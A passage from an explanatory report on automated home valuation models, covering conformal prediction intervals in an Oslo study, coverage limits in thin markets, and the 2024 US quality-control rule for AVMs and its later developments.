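They combined each measure with four ways of choosing the percentile. The first weighted all the held-back sales equally, and the second used only those in the same city district. The third gave nearby sales more weight, with the weight falling by half at 800 metres, and the fourth used only sales within one kilometre.

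All 16 combinations came close to 90% coverage across the city. Dividing the error by the estimate gave the narrowest intervals, with a median width of about 32% of the sale price. For an apartment at the average price of NOK 4.28 million, that is almost NOK 1.4 million. The model was accurate by the usual measures, with 71% of its estimates within 10% of the price and 93.8% within 20%. A bank that sees only the median error, about NOK 240,000, would have little idea how wide a 90% interval needs to be.

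The combinations differed more in how evenly they covered the city. With errors in kroner and one percentile for all of Oslo, some areas had too much coverage and others too little. Separate percentiles made coverage most even between districts. When the researchers instead divided the map into a grid of 400 squares, about half of which contained sales, the two methods based on distance did better.

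Quantile regression, however, produced fairly even coverage with a single percentile for the whole city, and adding distance barely improved it. Hjort and colleagues conclude that quantile regression is generally the best choice. Weighting by distance therefore mainly helps intervals that otherwise ignore location. Their simulation with invented prices supports this, since the simplest method was good enough where errors were equally large everywhere, and distance helped most where error size changed sharply over short distances.

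Later studies extend the idea but don't establish how well it performs in thin markets. Hjort and colleagues cite a 2024 study of San Francisco by Bastos and Paquette, which also found that quantile regression gave fairly even coverage across different kinds of home. In another 2024 study, Hjort, Williams and Pensar grouped Norwegian municipalities where valuation errors had a similar spread, whether or not the municipalities were near each other. Their method resembles Ren and colleagues' grouping of Seattle tracts and has the same weakness where sales are few.

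### Too few sales for an interval

Oslo is an easy place to use nearby sales. Every apartment in the data had at least 98 other homes in the surrounding 250-metre squares. The researchers widened the search by 500 metres when they found no held-back sale within a kilometre, but they rarely had to.

In a thin market, the arithmetic of the guarantee becomes a limit. With n held-back sales, the widest interval the data can support is the one set by the largest error. A new error is equally likely to take any of n + 1 places, so the chance that it is no larger than that is

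n / (n + 1)

With four local sales, a finite prediction interval can guarantee at most 80% coverage, so those sales alone cannot support a 90% guarantee. Nine sales are just enough, but then a single odd sale determines the interval's width for the whole neighbourhood.

Even with nine held-back sales, the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine that could have been drawn. About 13% of the time, all nine errors would be so small that the interval covered fewer than 80% of later sales. With 99 held-back sales, coverage would fall that low well under 1% of the time.

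Low local coverage also takes a long time to detect. If an interval meant to cover 90% of sales really covers 80%, the shortfall equals two standard errors after about 36 sales, or nine months at four sales a month. With coverage of 85%, reaching two standard errors takes about 144 sales, or three years.

The modeller can make the interval finite by adding older or more distant sales, but this weakens the coverage guarantee because those sales may not resemble the local ones. Conformal prediction can't replace the missing local evidence, and it can show how little there is only if the modeller keeps the local errors separate.

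### When prices move or sellers choose

Hjort and colleagues assigned sales to the three parts at random, so the model learned from apartments sold in the same months as those it was tested on. They note that random assignment is common in research and avoids the question of how an AVM performs on later sales. They did not study how to adjust the intervals when prices drift.

A fall in prices can make a prediction interval much less reliable. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and an interval of 16% either way covers 90% of sales, roughly as in Oslo. If prices then fall by 7% before the homes sell, as in the Opendoor example, coverage drops to about 81%. The share of homes that sell for less than the bottom of the interval rises from 5% to about 18%, and those are the homes on which a lender or an iBuyer loses money.

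Some versions of conformal prediction give recent errors more weight, or widen the interval after a run of misses. Hjort and colleagues mention such methods but did not test them. The methods work best when prices arrive quickly. They would help an iBuyer less, because it learns the errors in its resale forecasts only months later.

Adverse selection can make the guarantee fail even if prices stay level. Suppose 1,000 owners ask an iBuyer for an offer, and its intervals have exactly 90% coverage, with 50 homes worth less than the bottom of their intervals and 50 worth more than the top. If 100 owners accept, about the rate at Zillow Offers, and they include all 50 whose homes are badly overvalued, half of the company's purchases are worth less than the bottom of their intervals. This is the worst case, because real owners don't know their homes' values that well. Testing the intervals on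 the held-back sales can't detect this problem, because those owners sold to ordinary buyers instead of deciding whether to accept the model's price.

### Declining to value a home

A lender can use a good prediction interval to decide when to decline an AVM's estimate, but the cutoff should depend on the size of the loan as well as the width of the interval. Suppose a borrower wants $240,000 against a home valued at $300,000. If the home is in the city and the interval is 13.5% either way, the bottom is $259,500, which is still above the loan. If the home is remote and the interval is 29% either way, the bottom is $213,000, and the lender should ask for an appraisal. If the owner of the remote home wanted only $150,000, the same estimate would be good enough.

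This rule works only if the intervals are wider for homes that are harder to value. The simplest conformal method gives every home an interval of the same width in kroner or dollars, and dividing the errors by the estimate makes the width the same percentage for every home. With either method, a farmhouse gets the same interval as a flat with the same estimated price, even though the farmhouse is harder to value. To decline by width, a lender would need quantile regression, local percentiles or something similar.

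Declining to value homes with wide intervals also changes the coverage of the estimates that remain. If 500 homes have narrow intervals that cover 84% of prices and another 500 have wide ones that cover 96%, overall coverage is 90%, but a lender who discards the wide intervals is left with 84% coverage. The modeller can avoid this by applying the same cutoff to the held-back sales and calculating the percentile only from those that pass.

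An appraiser who takes over the declined homes can see the damp and the state of the roof, but also makes mistakes. *The Architecture of Trust* describes a study of 8,531 homes that two appraisers valued, on average 82 days apart. They gave the home the same condition rating only 32.3% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the floor areas they reported differed by more than 100 square feet. A tax office has to value every home, but it could still use the width of the prediction interval to decide which homes a caseworker should see first.

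### What the US rule covers

Lenders in the United States must now control the quality of their AVMs, though they need not produce prediction intervals. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that required regulators to write quality-control standards for these models. Six federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, proposed a rule in June 2023 and adopted it in August 2024. It took effect on October 1, 2025. The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) sets out the agencies' reasoning and their answers to about 50 comments.

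The rule applies to companies that make mortgages and to those that turn them into securities, chiefly Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It covers these companies' use of an AVM to value a borrower's main home for certain decisions, including whether to grant, change or end a mortgage, cut a credit line secured on the home, or waive an appraisal. The home can be a house, a flat or a manufactured home, and may contain up to four units.

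For an appraisal waiver, the lender sends Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac the contract price, or its own estimate if the borrower is refinancing. The company then uses its model to decide whether that figure is acceptable. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are responsible for the quality of these models because they, not the lenders, use them to decide on waivers. Many commenters also said that lenders would struggle to check the models, since the two companies keep their data and tests secret.

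The agencies excluded AVMs that licensed appraisers use in their own work, because an appraiser must be able to support the value independently. The rule does cover AVMs used in "evaluations", the simpler valuations that banks may use for loans exempt from a full appraisal. It doesn't cover second homes. It also doesn't cover a Zestimate on a web page, an iBuyer's offer or a tax valuation, because these aren't used to make mortgage decisions.

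The rule also excludes models that lenders use only to monitor existing loans or to check a completed valuation. The agencies reasoned that the law applies when a lender determines a home's value, and that a narrower rule would cost less. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover every use. Their case is stronger in thin markets, where a bank may hold a loan for years without seeing a nearby sale. If its monitoring model overestimates home values after prices fall, the bank won't know how many of its loans exceed the value of the homes securing them.

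### Five standards and no accuracy threshold

Each company must adopt policies, practices, procedures and control systems so that its AVMs meet standards designed to:

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- guard against manipulated data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- make companies test and review random samples of valuations
- comply with nondiscrimination laws

Congress wrote the first four, and the agencies added the fifth.

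The rule doesn't set a maximum median error, a minimum coverage or a number of sales to test. "A high level of confidence" isn't a statistical confidence level either. Each company decides what suits its size, complexity and the risk of its loans.

A lender could therefore meet the testing standard and still overlook the problem with remote homes. Suppose it tests a random sample of 100 valuations with 90% intervals, and the sample contains 90 city homes and 10 remote ones with the coverage in the earlier example. It should find about six misses among the city homes and four among the remote ones. The total of ten is what 90% intervals should produce, so the AVM passes. A careful lender would report the two groups separately or sample more remote homes, and the rule allows it to do so.

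The lender also needs prices to compare with the estimates, and refinancing loans don't provide any.

Other bodies are more specific. The IAAO sets numerical limits for tax valuations, such as one on the COD. The European AVM Alliance's glossary separates bias from dispersion, so lenders and vendors who use it can at least report the same quantities. Unlike the US rule, the glossary doesn't require lenders to test anything. Fixed limits can also mislead, because an assessor can meet the COD limit and still overvalue cheap homes.

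### Objections and the agencies' replies

Most commenters supported the flexible approach, but a minority wanted firmer requirements. One argued that community banks might need clear instructions. Another proposed standard confidence scores, along with basic statistics on how recent, near and similar a model's data are. Those statistics would have been especially useful in thin markets, where they would show when a valuation rests on a few old sales from a neighboring town.

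The agencies replied that AVMs and lenders vary too much for uniform rules, that changes in technology would soon make such rules unmanageable, and that existing guidance already gave lenders detailed advice. This is a reasonable argument against requiring a particular kind of model, but a weaker one against requiring lenders to report their errors, since the difference between an estimate and a sale price means the same thing whether the estimate came from a regression or a neural network.

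One commenter wanted a consumer definition of AVMs that disclosed how uncertain their estimates are. The agencies declined because that would depart from the definition in the law. The borrower may therefore see a single value even if the lender has an interval.

Several commenters said the rule should bind the vendors that build AVMs, because lenders have no control over how the models are built. The agencies answered that the law names lenders and issuers, who can ask vendors for help but remain responsible. A lender can test a model's accuracy without seeing inside it, by saving the estimates and comparing them with later sale prices. The harder problem for a small lender is collecting enough prices to detect a bias.

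An independent tester could pool sales from the whole country, as AVMetrics does. Several commenters wanted an official testing body and an organisation to set standards. The agencies agreed that such bodies could help but did not create any.

The nondiscrimination standard drew the most opposition. Critics argued that the law already banned discrimination, that documented cases of bias in AVMs were uncommon, and that small lenders had neither the data nor the staff to look for it. One warned that community banks might return to appraisals and make fewer loans in rural areas, where AVMs were cheaper. The agencies replied that the standard would make lenders check specifically for discrimination, and that one biased AVM can do widespread harm because it values so many homes. Studies have found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods, but researchers disagree about the causes,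 so a lender that finds such a gap still has to work out whether the gap breaks the law.

The American Bankers Association objected to the whole proposal. It wrote in 2023 that an AVM can value a home in minutes at a fraction of the cost of an appraisal, and that the extra burden would probably discourage lenders from using AVMs. The agencies expected the rule to cost lenders less because it was flexible and many of them already had controls in place.

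### The rule in late 2026

The rule still appears to be in force. A resolution to nullify the Federal Reserve's part of it was introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2025 and was still in committee a year later, according to the unofficial bill tracker congress.wiki. No repeal or amendment had been reported by early December 2026.

However, regulators have replaced some of the guidance that the agencies cited when they refused to write more detailed standards. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The small banks that wanted clearer instructions may therefore find less help in it, though separate guidance on appraisals still covers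 AVMs.

In March 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on mortgage lending. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the order directs regulators to consider wider use of alternative valuation models and fewer appraisals for low-risk loans.

Three banking associations responded in August by asking regulators to exempt home loans of up to $625,000 from the appraisal requirement, up from $400,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). They also want banks to be allowed to use automated tools as the main check on a home's value without asking their regulator first.

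A coalition of appraisers opposed a similar increase, to $650,000, in a letter published by the Appraisal Institute. The coalition asked regulators to first provide evidence that fewer appraisals would not create unacceptable risks. Both sides have a financial interest, since appraisers would lose work under the change and banks would save money.

The size of a loan is a poor guide to whether an AVM can value the home. The rural homes that Bogin and Shui studied sold for about $220,000 on average, so a typical loan on one would fall far below even the present limit. Yet their best model was typically off by about 30%. A flat in a tower with many recent sales would be much easier to value, but a $700,000 loan on it would exceed the limit under either proposal. Both letters also support matching the valuation method to the risk of the loan, and the appraisers' letter lists the local market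 and the available data among the factors to consider. A lender could measure that risk by comparing the bottom of a tested prediction interval with the size of the loan.
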